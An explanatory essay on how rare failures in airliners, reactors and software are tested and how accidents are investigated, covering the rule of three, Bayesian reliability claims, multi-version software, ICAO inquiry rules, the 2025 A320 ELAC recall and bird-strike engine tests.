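# Testing complex technologies against rare failures, and how accidents are explained

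## Rare failures, tests and accident inquiries: the basic ideas

Some machines, such as airliners and nuclear reactors, can kill many people when they fail, so engineers try to make failures very rare. Before such a machine goes into service, its makers have to persuade a regulator that it is safe enough, mostly with tests and calculations. If it fails anyway, investigators try to work out why. Both jobs are hard because failures are rare. A fault that appears once in ten million uses will almost certainly not appear in a test of ten thousand uses, and when it does appear in service, investigators may have only one event to reason from.

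Most products don't face the first difficulty, because people can count their failures. In *The Aviation Paradox*, the sociologist Downer (2017) gives the example of army rifles, whose reliability is a summary of how often they have jammed so far. Nobody would accept learning a new reactor's reliability by counting its failures, so any claim about its reliability has to be made before it has operated.

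### Failure rate and exposure

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of use, and the unit depends on the system. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) distinguishes systems that work continuously, such as flight controls, from systems called on only in an emergency, such as the one that shuts down a reactor. Engineers count failures per hour for the first kind and failures per demand for the second. Exposure is the total amount of use, so the failure rate multiplied by the exposure gives the expected number of failures.

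IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, put the 2024 airline accident rate at 1.42 per million flights. Airlines flew 38.7 million flights in 2025, so at the 2024 rate they would have had about 55 accidents (1.42 × 38.7). They had 51, of which eight were fatal.

For reactors, the numbers are much smaller and much less certain. About 400 were running in 2011, so the world accumulated roughly 400 reactor-years each year. Downer cites an estimate of one serious meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, which gives 400 ÷ 3,000, or 0.13 meltdowns a year, or one every seven or eight years. He also cites a range from one per 1,300 to one per 3,600 reactor-years, which would mean one meltdown every three to nine years. The rate is uncertain partly because Fukushima can be counted as one meltdown or three, and with so few events, that choice changes the result considerably.

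Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot answers a billion queries a day and gives a dangerous answer once in every hundred million. Per use, this failure is more than a hundred times rarer than an airliner accident, but it would still happen ten times a day on average, or 3,650 times a year.

A failure rate means little without the exposure and the harm each failure would do. Downer remarks that a meltdown is far worse than a plane crash but that there are far more airliners than reactors, so both need about the same reliability per hour. An expected number of failures below one doesn't guarantee safety either. At 0.13 meltdowns a year, if meltdowns occur independently, the chance of at least one is about 12% in any given year and about 74% over ten years.

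### What a test without failures can show

Suppose each trial of a system fails with the same probability p, and no trial affects another. One trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, two in a row with (1 − p)², and n in a row with (1 − p)^n. A fairly bad system can get through a short test by luck. The tester wants a test long enough to make that luck implausible, and by convention "implausible" usually means a chance of 5%:

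(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. Hence

n ≈ 3/p

To claim a failure rate below p with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3/p trials with no failures. For 99% confidence, the number is about 4.6/p. Conversely, after n trials without failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed it to surgeons who were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. After 300 such operations, a surgeon can rule out only complication rates above 1 in 100, at 95% confidence.

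Suppose a reactor's emergency shutdown system must fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Under the rule, the system must pass 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 simulated emergencies without a failure (the exact figure is 2,995). Passing only 1,000 is much weaker evidence than it seems, because a system that fails once in 1,000 demands would pass that shorter test 37% of the time.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials without failure, 95% confidence | Trials without failure, 99% confidence | Time for the 95% test at one trial a minute |
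|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 4,600,000 | 5.7 years |

The third row is about as far as anyone gets in practice. Littlewood reports a test of roughly 46,000 demands on the software that protects Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Running many copies side by side takes less calendar time, but no company could afford enough copies to show the rate of one failure in a billion hours that aviation regulators ask of an airliner's critical systems.

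"95% confidence" that the failure rate is below p means that if the true rate were p or higher, at least 95 out of 100 such tests would produce at least one failure. It is easy to misread this as a 95% chance that the true rate is below p, but calculating that chance requires some prior view of the system. Littlewood gives the result of one simple calculation of this kind, in which a system that has run for t hours without failing can be given only a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours without failing.

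The limit 3/n is also an upper limit rather than an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower or zero. Drug regulators have companies apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that some of these can therefore be listed as more frequent than they really are.

All of this rests on assumptions, and in practice the assumptions cause more trouble than the algebra.

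The trials must be independent. A program that handles an input correctly once will almost always do so again, so a thousand repeats of that input count as one trial.

Test cases must also match the conditions of real use, which engineers call representativeness. Littlewood points out that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody can calculate a program's reliability under one pattern of use from tests under a different one. In the original safety assessment of the Sizewell software, the testing was intensive, but the test cases did not match the mix of demands that the plant would produce, so the 3/p rule did not apply. The experts used their judgement instead, and agreed that the evidence as a whole could support a failure rate of one in 1,000 demands, but not the one in 10,000 first required. A reassessment of the rest of the plant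 showed that one in 1,000 was enough.

It is also a mistake to apply the limit for a whole group to a subgroup. A drug trial with 3,000 patients and no liver failures gives a limit of 1 in 1,000 for patients like those in the trial. If only 300 of them were over 75, the limit for the over-75s is 1 in 100.

The system must also stay unchanged. When engineers fix a fault found in testing, Littlewood argues against counting the earlier successes towards the repaired version if the system is safety-critical. The repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. His conservative advice is to treat the repaired program as a new program and start counting again from zero.

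Finally, somebody has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking, whenever researchers report "zero events", how thoroughly they looked for events, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

### Wear and design faults

Machines fail in two different ways. In the first, a part deteriorates, as when a bearing wears down, a cable corrodes or a seal hardens with age. Copies of the same part fail at different times, and engineers can learn the pattern by running a sample until they break. Replacing the part restores the machine. The failure rate of such parts usually rises with age, so engineers learn little about how a pump will perform after ten years by testing a thousand new ones for a day.

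A design fault is an error in the plan, so every copy has it from the first day, and replacing one copy with another does not help. The fault causes a failure only under particular conditions. Software does not wear out, so all its failures come from design faults.

Reliability engineers often call wear failures "random" and design failures "systematic". Littlewood thinks these labels mislead, because they suggest that probability doesn't apply to design failures. A faulty program fails whenever it receives the triggering input, but nobody knows when that will next happen, so the time of the next failure is as uncertain as it is for a worn bearing. The 3/p rule applies to both kinds of failure, as long as the failure rate stays constant.

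Many design faults are hard to find because they so rarely cause failures. Littlewood reprints figures that Adams published in 1984 on faults in large IBM systems. About a third of the faults belonged to the rarest class, in which a single fault would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of running. No tester will find such a fault by waiting, but with a thousand installations in use, each one will appear somewhere about once every five years. Debugging also yields less and less as it goes on, because the frequent faults turn up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood analysed, the testers increased the total running time nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

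### Redundancy, hazard, certification and assurance

Redundancy means including duplicate parts so that the system still works if one fails. An airliner, for example, can land safely with one engine out. Redundancy also makes it easier to show that a system is reliable. If each of two parts fails with probability 1 in 10,000 over some period, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability 1 in 100 million. Testers can show the first figure by testing each part, then multiply to get the second, which they could never show directly.

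Multiplying the probabilities works only if the failures are independent. In a common-cause failure, several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason, such as a flock of birds flying into both engines. If just one failure in a hundred has a shared cause, the chance of losing both parts is about 1 in a million, a hundred times higher than the multiplication gives. Design faults are common causes by nature, because two identical computers running the same faulty program will both go wrong on the same input.

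A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as ice on a wing or a fuel leak near a hot surface. Engineers first list the hazards, then ask how often each might arise and what would keep it from causing an accident.

Certification is a regulator's formal acceptance that a design meets its safety rules. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration must approve each new type of airliner before it carries passengers.

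Assurance is the work of producing and checking the grounds for confidence that a system is safe. Those grounds can come from tests, calculations, inspections of the design and the record of earlier models.

### How an air accident inquiry works

Aviation has the most settled procedure for explaining accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes the common rules in *Annex 13* (2024) to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. ICAO's council adopted the first version in 1951, and the current edition is the thirteenth.

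The country where the aircraft came down opens the investigation, though it may hand all or part of it to another country or to a regional body. It also notifies the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built. An investigator-in-charge controls the wreckage and the flight recorders.

Each country must have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere, because the regulator certified the aircraft and the inquiry may find that it should not have.

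The inquiry's sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, and the investigators do not apportion blame or liability. Prosecutors and courts may still do so in separate proceedings, normally with different experts. ICAO also restricts the use of cockpit recordings, witness statements and similar records outside the inquiry, because pilots and mechanics may stop talking to investigators if they expect their words to be used in court. A designated authority in each country can release the records if it judges that the benefit outweighs the damage to this and later investigations.

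Manufacturers take part only through the countries represented in the investigation. The countries of registry, operation, design and manufacture may each appoint an accredited representative, and the last two may bring advisers whom the manufacturer proposes. These people can visit the site, examine the wreckage, attend the read-out of the recorders and join the discussions about causes. They work under the control of the investigator-in-charge and may not disclose what they learn without consent. The arrangement is uneasy because the engineers who understand the aircraft best work for the company with the most to lose from the findings. A country whose citizens died has a smaller role and may send an expert to visit the site, follow progress and receive the final report.

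When an accident attracts wide public attention, ICAO recommends that the authority publish a preliminary report of established facts within thirty days. Later the authority sends a draft of the final report to the countries involved, which have thirty days to comment, or sixty if they ask. It must then add the substance of a comment to the text or, if the commenting country prefers, print the comment as an appendix, so the final report can include a country's technical disagreement with the findings.

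The final report should appear within a year if possible. Otherwise, the authority must publish a statement on each anniversary. Inquiries often take longer, and IATA has complained that the delays hold up safety improvements, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. The recipient of a safety recommendation has ninety days to describe the action it is taking or explain why it will take none. If significant new evidence turns up, the country that investigated must reopen the case.

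ICAO defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that "led to" the accident. Contributing factors are those whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Countries may use either term or both, and their lists should include "deeper systemic" causes as well as immediate ones. These definitions are broad. If a stuck valve leads to an accident, for example, the causes also include the mechanic's decision to pass the valve, the airline's decision to stretch the inspection interval and the regulator's approval of the longer interval. The Annex has no rule for where to stop. The investigating authority decides how far to investigate, based on the lessons it expects to draw.

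### Two questions from sociology

Sociologists of engineering study both tests and accident inquiries because each produces a conclusion that other people treat as settled.

They ask how a test result comes to count as proof. A test always differs from real use in countless ways, and someone has to decide which differences matter. Downer describes Donald MacKenzie's work on American ballistic missiles, which found that the engineers closest to the tests privately doubted how much those tests revealed about a missile fired in war. Other scholars think such worries are overdone, since most engineered things work well enough most of the time. Downer accepts this for ordinary engineering, but argues that even a small doubt about the test undermines a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

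Sociologists who study inquiries ask how investigators come to name a cause. In the valve case, the evidence alone does not settle whether the report should trace the cause only to the mechanic or further back to the regulator. Someone has to choose, and sociologists want to know who had a say in that choice and what those people assumed was normal.

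## Airliner flight-control software and the one-in-a-billion-hours requirement

On a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilots' controls send electrical signals to computers, and the computers move the elevators, ailerons and rudder. A serious enough error in those computers could destroy the aircraft, so regulators apply the strictest numerical requirement in aviation safety to flight control. Each kind of catastrophic failure should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for 114,000 years to log a billion hours.

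### Where the figure comes from

Regulators worked backwards from the accident record. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. If new designs were to be no worse, all their systems together could cause one accident per ten million hours. Nobody knew how many different system failures could destroy an aircraft, so the regulators assumed a hundred and gave each an equal share:

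10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

European regulators call the hundred an arbitrary assumption in their guidance on the rule. Each of the hundred is a "failure condition", such as the loss of all pitch control from any cause.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. A failure condition with a rate of exactly once per billion flight hours has about a one-in-ten chance of occurring at least once in that time, which implies a total of 100 million flight hours, or about 3,300 per aircraft per year. With a hundred such conditions, all at the limit, the fleet would suffer about ten catastrophic failures. Littlewood and Strigini therefore don't find the requirement unreasonable, but they point out that the American version of the figure leaves out software faults.

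### Why testing cannot reach it

By the 3/p rule, a tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour needs three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one test rig. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, examined the ways a tester might try to avoid such a long test.

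Researchers calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure if the requirement were a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. That is ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours.

| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

At 10⁻⁹ per hour, each wait for a failure is a tenth as long, but testing 10,000 copies at once would still take eleven years. Fault-tolerant flight computers are expensive, and Butler and Finelli thought a project could rarely afford to test more than ten. Testers would also need to see several failures, because one gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

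Testers could try to save time by feeding in inputs faster than they would arrive in flight. The time saved depends on how often the program acts in service. A program that acts once a month can get through centuries of simulated service in an afternoon, and if each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure falls to 16 days. Software that shuts down a reactor is closer to this kind, which helps explain why testers could attempt the Sizewell tests. A flight-control program takes in ten or more inputs a second and already uses most of its computer's capacity, so feeding it inputs faster would save little time. Testers also have to check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

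Programmers repair faults during testing, so perhaps they could use the trend in failures to predict the repaired program's failure rate without a new test. A reliability-growth model does this with a formula fitted to the record of failures and fixes. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One of the programs failed on 98% of its inputs after the first fix, 11% after the second, and less than 0.1% after the sixth. On the fitted line, each fix cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value.

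A ten-hour flight at ten inputs a second contains 360,000 inputs, so the program may fail on no more than about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵. If the line holds, the program reaches that rate after 23 fixes. But the programmers can't fix the 23rd fault until it causes a failure, which at its predicted rate would take another 340,000 years of running. For the other five programs in the experiment, the predicted wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli had assumed, in the model's favour, that its line would hold across twelve orders of magnitude for which there was no data.

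Mechanical engineers can also overload the product. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, so engineers can learn a good deal about long service under a light load from a short test under a heavy one. As Littlewood and Strigini explain, software has no such continuity. A program may handle 9 and 11 correctly and fail on 10, and there is usually no equivalent of a heavier load.

### What a failure-free run is worth

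The usual reply is that aircraft makers know far more about a program than how it performed in tests. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much that extra knowledge would have to contribute. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in.

Let λ be the program's unknown failure rate per hour, and suppose that the assessor starts by treating every value of λ as equally plausible. A program with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀). After t₀ hours without a failure, the assessor's belief about λ therefore follows the curve t₀e^(−λt₀), which gives little weight to high rates. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over this curve gives

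P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the answer is one half, which is the 50:50 result from the previous section. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance that the program will fail during a ten-hour flight is 10/1,010, or about 1%. To bring the chance of a failure in the next hour down to one in a billion, the assessor needs a billion clean hours.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting belief is unrealistic, because it gives a lot of weight to programs so bad that they would fail within minutes. So they worked backwards, calculating what an assessor would have to believe before a test to reach a given confidence after it. In one of their examples, the target is an even chance that the program will run for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. The assessor has to start by giving the program a 45.8% chance, which 1,000 hours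 without failure raise to 50%, so almost all of the confidence comes from what the assessor believed before the test.

Littlewood and Strigini found that the developers' track record supports only modest claims about a new program's reliability. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, the eleventh program still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. "Success" here means that a program actually achieved ultra-high reliability, which nobody can know until it has been in service for a very long time.

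Littlewood, Strigini and several colleagues later developed a more constructive approach, conservative Bayesian inference. No honest assessor can supply a whole curve of belief about λ. The assessor instead states one limited belief, and the mathematics finds the most pessimistic curve that is consistent with it. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program contains no dangerous fault at all and will say nothing about the other 10%. In the worst case, the other 10% all sits on one failure rate λ. After t₀ clean hours, the expected failure rate is then

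0.1 × λe^(−λt₀) / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−λt₀))

A very high λ would almost certainly have shown up in the test, and a very low λ would do little harm. The worst value is in between, near 1/t₀, where the expression is about 0.04/t₀. With the flat starting belief, the chance of failure in the next hour was about 1/t₀, so this assessor can claim a rate 25 times lower from the same test. The chance of running as long again without failure is at least 97%, instead of 50%.

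On these assumptions, a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour needs 39 million clean hours instead of a billion. Ten test rigs would still take about 450 years, but a fleet of 1,000 airliners would log the hours in twelve. An assessor who was 99% sure at the start would need only 3.7 million hours, a little over a year for that fleet. The method is therefore most useful in the first years of service. It doesn't help much before the first passenger flight, and somebody still has to defend the 90%. That belief also concerns one version of the program, so an update calls for a new argument. (The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars, with miles in place of hours.)

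### Programs written separately

If no one can test a single program to a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, one option is to build the system from several less reliable programs. Separate teams write three versions from the same specification, and a voter passes on any answer that at least two of them agree on. The system then fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, the chance of this is about 3p² per input. In Butler and Finelli's example, p is one in a million and the system receives one input a second, so it would fail about once in 100 million hours. Testers can run a million inputs, so this rate appears achievable.

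If the three versions can't be assumed to fail independently, their combined failure probability could be anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred per hour.

Hardware failures can plausibly be independent, because two circuit boards in separate boxes with separate power supplies are unlikely to burn out together. But programming errors come from people's reasoning, and people who read the same specification may make mistakes in the same place.

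In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on seven inputs in 10,000. Had the versions failed independently, two or more would have failed together on fewer than 200 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

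Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed multi-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues objected that the students had worked less strictly than the method requires. Knight and Leveson published a reply in 1990. Professional teams might share fewer mistakes, so the experiment may have overstated the size of the effect. The objection is weaker against the main finding, because Butler and Finelli report that other researchers ran similar experiments and also found that failures coincided. Littlewood and Strigini likewise conclude from the experiments that several versions are more reliable than one, but by much less than if their failures were independent.

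Littlewood and a colleague, Miller, had an explanation that doesn't assume any shared mistakes. Some inputs are harder than others. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of inputs are hard, and that every version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. Multiplying the two failure rates would give one in a million as the chance that both versions fail together, but the true figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. Even if the teams never influence each other, one version's failure is a sign that the input is hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

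Butler and Finelli stayed out of the quarrel over the students because they thought no experiment of this kind could settle the matter for an airliner. Researchers have to see coincident failures to learn about them, so they have to use programs that fail fairly often. Although such experiments can show that independence fails for ordinary programs, they can never show that it holds for ultra-reliable ones. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two fail together once in ten million hours. A tester could run the system for 100 years, most likely see no coincident failure, and conclude that the versions were independent. Multiplying their failure rates would then give a system failure rate more than 300 times too low.

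### Redundancy as an argument

The same difficulty affects backups of every kind. In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) traces the modern use of redundancy to the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed in 1956 how to build a reliable computer out of unreliable vacuum tubes. Downer accepts that backups make aircraft safer, but he objects to multiplying their failure probabilities to prove reliability, because the calculation assumes that they fail independently and nobody has measured whether they do. Measuring this would mean testing the parts together as one system, which takes as long as testing any other system to the same level of reliability.

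Engineers try to make backups independent by designing them differently, but someone has to decide which differences matter. Two teams can use different programming languages and still share a textbook, a specification and an idea of what a normal flight looks like. In 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. The industry had thought the loss of all four so unlikely that pilots learned to treat signs of it as an instrument fault.

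A system with backups also needs a way to detect that a part has failed and switch to another. Giving that mechanism its own backup would require another mechanism to manage the two, so at some point the system depends on a single device working. Designers also have to guess how the parts will fail. In 2005, a Boeing 777 leaving Perth in Australia pitched up on its own after an accelerometer failed. There was a spare, but the designers had assumed that a broken accelerometer would put out zero volts. This one put out a high voltage, which the computer mishandled.

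The European Space Agency lost its first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 because the guidance computer and its identical backup had the same design fault. Each produced a number too large for it to handle, and they shut down within milliseconds of each other. The rocket then broke up.

### Grading the work instead of the program

Aviation regulators long ago gave up on setting a numerical reliability target for software. Littlewood and Strigini quote a passage from the industry's software standard in which its committee says it examined methods of estimating how likely errors were to remain after a program had been checked, found none trustworthy enough, and therefore set no figures. The current edition, DO-178C, published in 2011, takes the same position.

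Under DO-178C, developers first ask what would happen if the software misbehaved. Software that could cause the loss of the aircraft is level A, and software with no effect on safety is level E. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet, from 71 at level A to 26 at level D, and how much of their work other people must check. At level A, for example, developers must trace every piece of code to a written requirement, and their tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. A program that meets all 71 objectives has been scrutinized heavily, but nobody can use that to calculate how many failures to expect per hour.

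Littlewood and Strigini were unhappy with this. If 10⁻⁹ came out of a sound analysis of the risk to passengers, they argued, then it has to cover every cause, including design faults, and a regulator can't exempt the software because its reliability is hard to prove. They preferred designs that ask less of the software. Britain's nuclear inspectors, for instance, would not credit safety-critical software with anything better than one failure in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more had to have a separate safety system. An airliner that depends on computers to stay under control has less room for this. (Airliners have nonetheless turned out very reliable, largely because their makers change designs slowly and learn from service.)

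Leaving out the software's failure probability can also lead engineers to spend money on the wrong part of a system. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes a system that fails if a program and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a separate part fails. The backup fails with probability 1 in 100, and the separate part with probability 1 in 100,000. Analysts often enter a failure rate of practically zero for the program, which makes the separate part look like the main danger. If the program's real figure is also 1 in 100, and the failures are independent, the program and its backup fail together with probability 1 in 10,000, which is ten times as likely as a failure of the separate part.

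Ashmore argues that even a figure accurate only to a factor of ten would prevent such mistakes, and that testers can sometimes get one. His colleagues built a test system that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million possible inputs, which a 32-core machine can test in under four hours at that speed. For larger programs, a few million random tests can support a claim of one failure in a million uses. Ashmore takes that calculation from a 2011 paper by Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues, an early work on conservative claims.

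This is consistent with Butler and Finelli. Ashmore's best cases are small programs that give one answer to one input. He agrees that software that runs continuously needs millions of hours of testing instead of millions of tests, which is barely plausible even at one failure in a million hours. He also says that his tests would miss mistakes in the requirements and any difference in behavior between the test computer and the one in the aircraft.

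### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air, on its way from Cancún to Newark, when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These figures come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose text appears on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) wrongly reported that nobody was hurt.

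JetBlue traced the fault to one of the two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and replaced that computer, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. The upset likely happened as one ELAC was handing over to the other, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from France's accident investigation agency, the BEA. If so, the backup took over as intended, but the aircraft still pitched down hard enough to hurt people.

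Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on, and that about 6,000 aircraft might need a fix. European and American regulators made the fix compulsory the same day. According to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*, the European regulator said that in the worst case an elevator could move violently enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

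The physical event behind this is an ordinary one called a single-event upset, in which a high-energy particle strikes a memory chip and flips a bit from 0 to 1 or back. It happens more often at altitude, where there is less air overhead to stop the particles. A safety engineer pointed out in a mailing-list discussion, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, that regulators have long required makers to guard against it. One standard protection is to store three copies of each important value, so that the computer can reject a copy that disagrees with the other two. The engineer understood that version L104 of the ELAC software had introduced the weakness. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, likewise reports that Airbus traced it to a recent release. The remedy was to replace L104 with version L103+.

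Butler and Finelli had distinguished software from hardware, which particles can upset. On Airbus's account, the particle upset the hardware, and whether the bad value reached the elevators depended on the software's design. Testing every possible input on a healthy computer would not have found the weakness. If 6,000 aircraft each fly 3,300 hours a year, they log about 20 million hours in total, so a fault that appears once in 20 million hours will occur about once a year across the fleet. The JetBlue upset was not catastrophic, so it doesn't by itself show that the A320 fails to meet the 10⁻⁹ requirement.

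Investigators have established much less than the recall might suggest. The NTSB says only that Airbus, in a preliminary assessment, identified a concern with the ELAC software design as a "possible contributing factor". The NTSB sent the ELACs to their maker, Thales, in France, and its investigators attended the examination. Other components went to their own manufacturers. The source of the particle is also unsettled, as Airbus spoke of solar radiation and Daniels of cosmic radiation. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, a space-weather explainer, calls a high-energy particle only the most likely trigger. A flipped bit normally leaves no damage on the chip, so laboratory work may never confirm it. Daniels described the investigation as still open in 2026, and no final report appears to have come out by early October, a few weeks before ICAO's one-year target.

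## Jet engines tested with birds and broken fan blades

Nobody can list in advance the inputs on which a flight-control program will fail, but engine makers know two of the events they have to prepare for, bird strikes and broken fan blades. They test for both by firing dead birds from a cannon into a running engine and by breaking off a blade while the engine turns at full speed.

Under the rules, an engine has to pass each test only once. Treated as a sample of all the bird strikes the engine will meet, one pass gives almost no evidence of how often it would fail. With a single trial, the formula behind the 3/p rule becomes 1 − p = 0.05, so a pass excludes, at 95% confidence, only engines that would fail in more than 95% of strikes. Engineers can conclude more because they try to make the test harsher than most real strikes. They reason, as with the beam in the previous section, that an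 engine that survives a heavy bird at full power should also survive a lighter bird at lower power. This reasoning works only if they know which conditions are harsher.

### The bird tests

Most airliners have turbofan engines, with a large fan at the front. The fan pushes most of the air around the engine's core. The rest enters the core, where compressors squeeze it, burning fuel heats it, and turbines draw off the energy that drives the fan. A bird that flies into the engine can wreck the fan or the core.

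The United States had no standard for engines ingesting birds before 1965, according to the FAA's *Turbine Engine Bird Ingestion Standards*. In 1960, an Eastern Air Lines flight hit a flock of starlings after leaving Boston and crashed into the bay, killing 62 people. Under the current rule, *Bird ingestion* in the eCFR (the US government's online rulebook), the birds used in a test depend on the area of the engine's inlet. The table compares an engine the size of the A320's (1.35 to 2.5 square metres) with the largest engines (4.5 square metres or more).

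| Test | Birds, A320-size engine | Birds, largest engines | Bird speed | Engine power | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large single bird | One of 2.75 kg | One of 3.65 kg | 200 knots | Full takeoff | No dangerous failure, but the engine may stop |
| Medium flock | One of 1.15 kg and three to five of 0.70 kg | Four of 1.15 kg | The most damaging speed in normal flight below 1,500 feet | Full takeoff | Lose no more than 25% of thrust, run for 20 minutes |
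| Small flock | Sixteen of 85 g | Sixteen of 85 g | As for the medium flock | Full takeoff | As for the medium flock |
| Large flocking bird | None | One of 2.50 kg | 200 knots | 90% of takeoff | Keep at least 50% of takeoff thrust, run for 20 minutes |
| Bird into the core during climb | One of 1.15 kg | One of 1.15 kg | 261 knots | Lowest climb power at 3,000 feet | Keep or recover 50% of takeoff thrust, run for 20 minutes |

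Engineers bolt the engine to an outdoor stand, run it up to the required power and fire the birds at it with compressed air. They aim the single large bird at the most vulnerable exposed point on the fan blades, then leave the throttle alone for 15 seconds. Even if the bird ruins the engine, the engine passes unless the impact causes one of a list of dangerous effects, such as debris breaking through the casing, an uncontrolled fire or an inability to shut the engine down.

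For the medium flock, all the birds enter the engine within about a second. The engineers aim the heaviest at the core and a second at the most vulnerable point on the fan blades, and spread the others evenly across the front. They then leave the throttle alone for two minutes. Over the next 18 minutes, they reduce the power in steps to the approach-idle setting and briefly raise it again. The engine must keep running throughout. The maker can skip the small-flock test if the medium birds went into the blades.

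Before the bird test, the maker has to work out, by analysis or by testing parts, which speed and aim points would do the most damage. The test therefore depends on a theory of how birds damage engines.

### The blade-release test

A fan blade that breaks off at full speed can go through the side of the engine, and the unbalanced fan then shakes everything attached to it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Blade containment and rotor unbalance tests* requires engineers to run the engine at its maximum permitted speed and make its most critical fan or compressor blade fail at the outermost groove that holds it, so that nearly the whole blade flies off. The engine must contain the damage for at least 15 seconds without catching fire or breaking its mountings, unless the damage shuts it down sooner.

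The rule requires the same test with a turbine blade. The maker may substitute analysis only for the test that unbalances the engine less, and only after showing that the analysis is equivalent to the test. A maker can also skip the large-bird test by showing that the blade-release test is more severe.

### Which bird, and how many

Downer (2009), in *Epistemological Chicken*, studied the disputes over these tests. He found that the FAA specified the weight of the birds but not the species. Engineers often used chickens, which are cheap and easy to get but rarely end up in jet engines outside of tests. After an American Airlines engine sucked in a cormorant in 2004 and was heavily damaged, the airline's spokesman said cormorants were chunkier and bonier than other birds.

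The spokesman had a point, because a fan cuts a bird into slices and the damage depends partly on the mass of each slice. If a fan has b blades and turns n times a second, bn blades pass any given point each second. A bird moving at speed v travels v/(bn) between one blade and the next, which is the thickness of each slice. For example, a fan with 24 blades turning 5,000 times a minute would make 2,000 cuts a second, so a bird arriving at 200 knots (103 metres per second) would be cut into slices about 5 cm thick. The mass of a slice is its thickness times the bird's cross-sectional area times its density.

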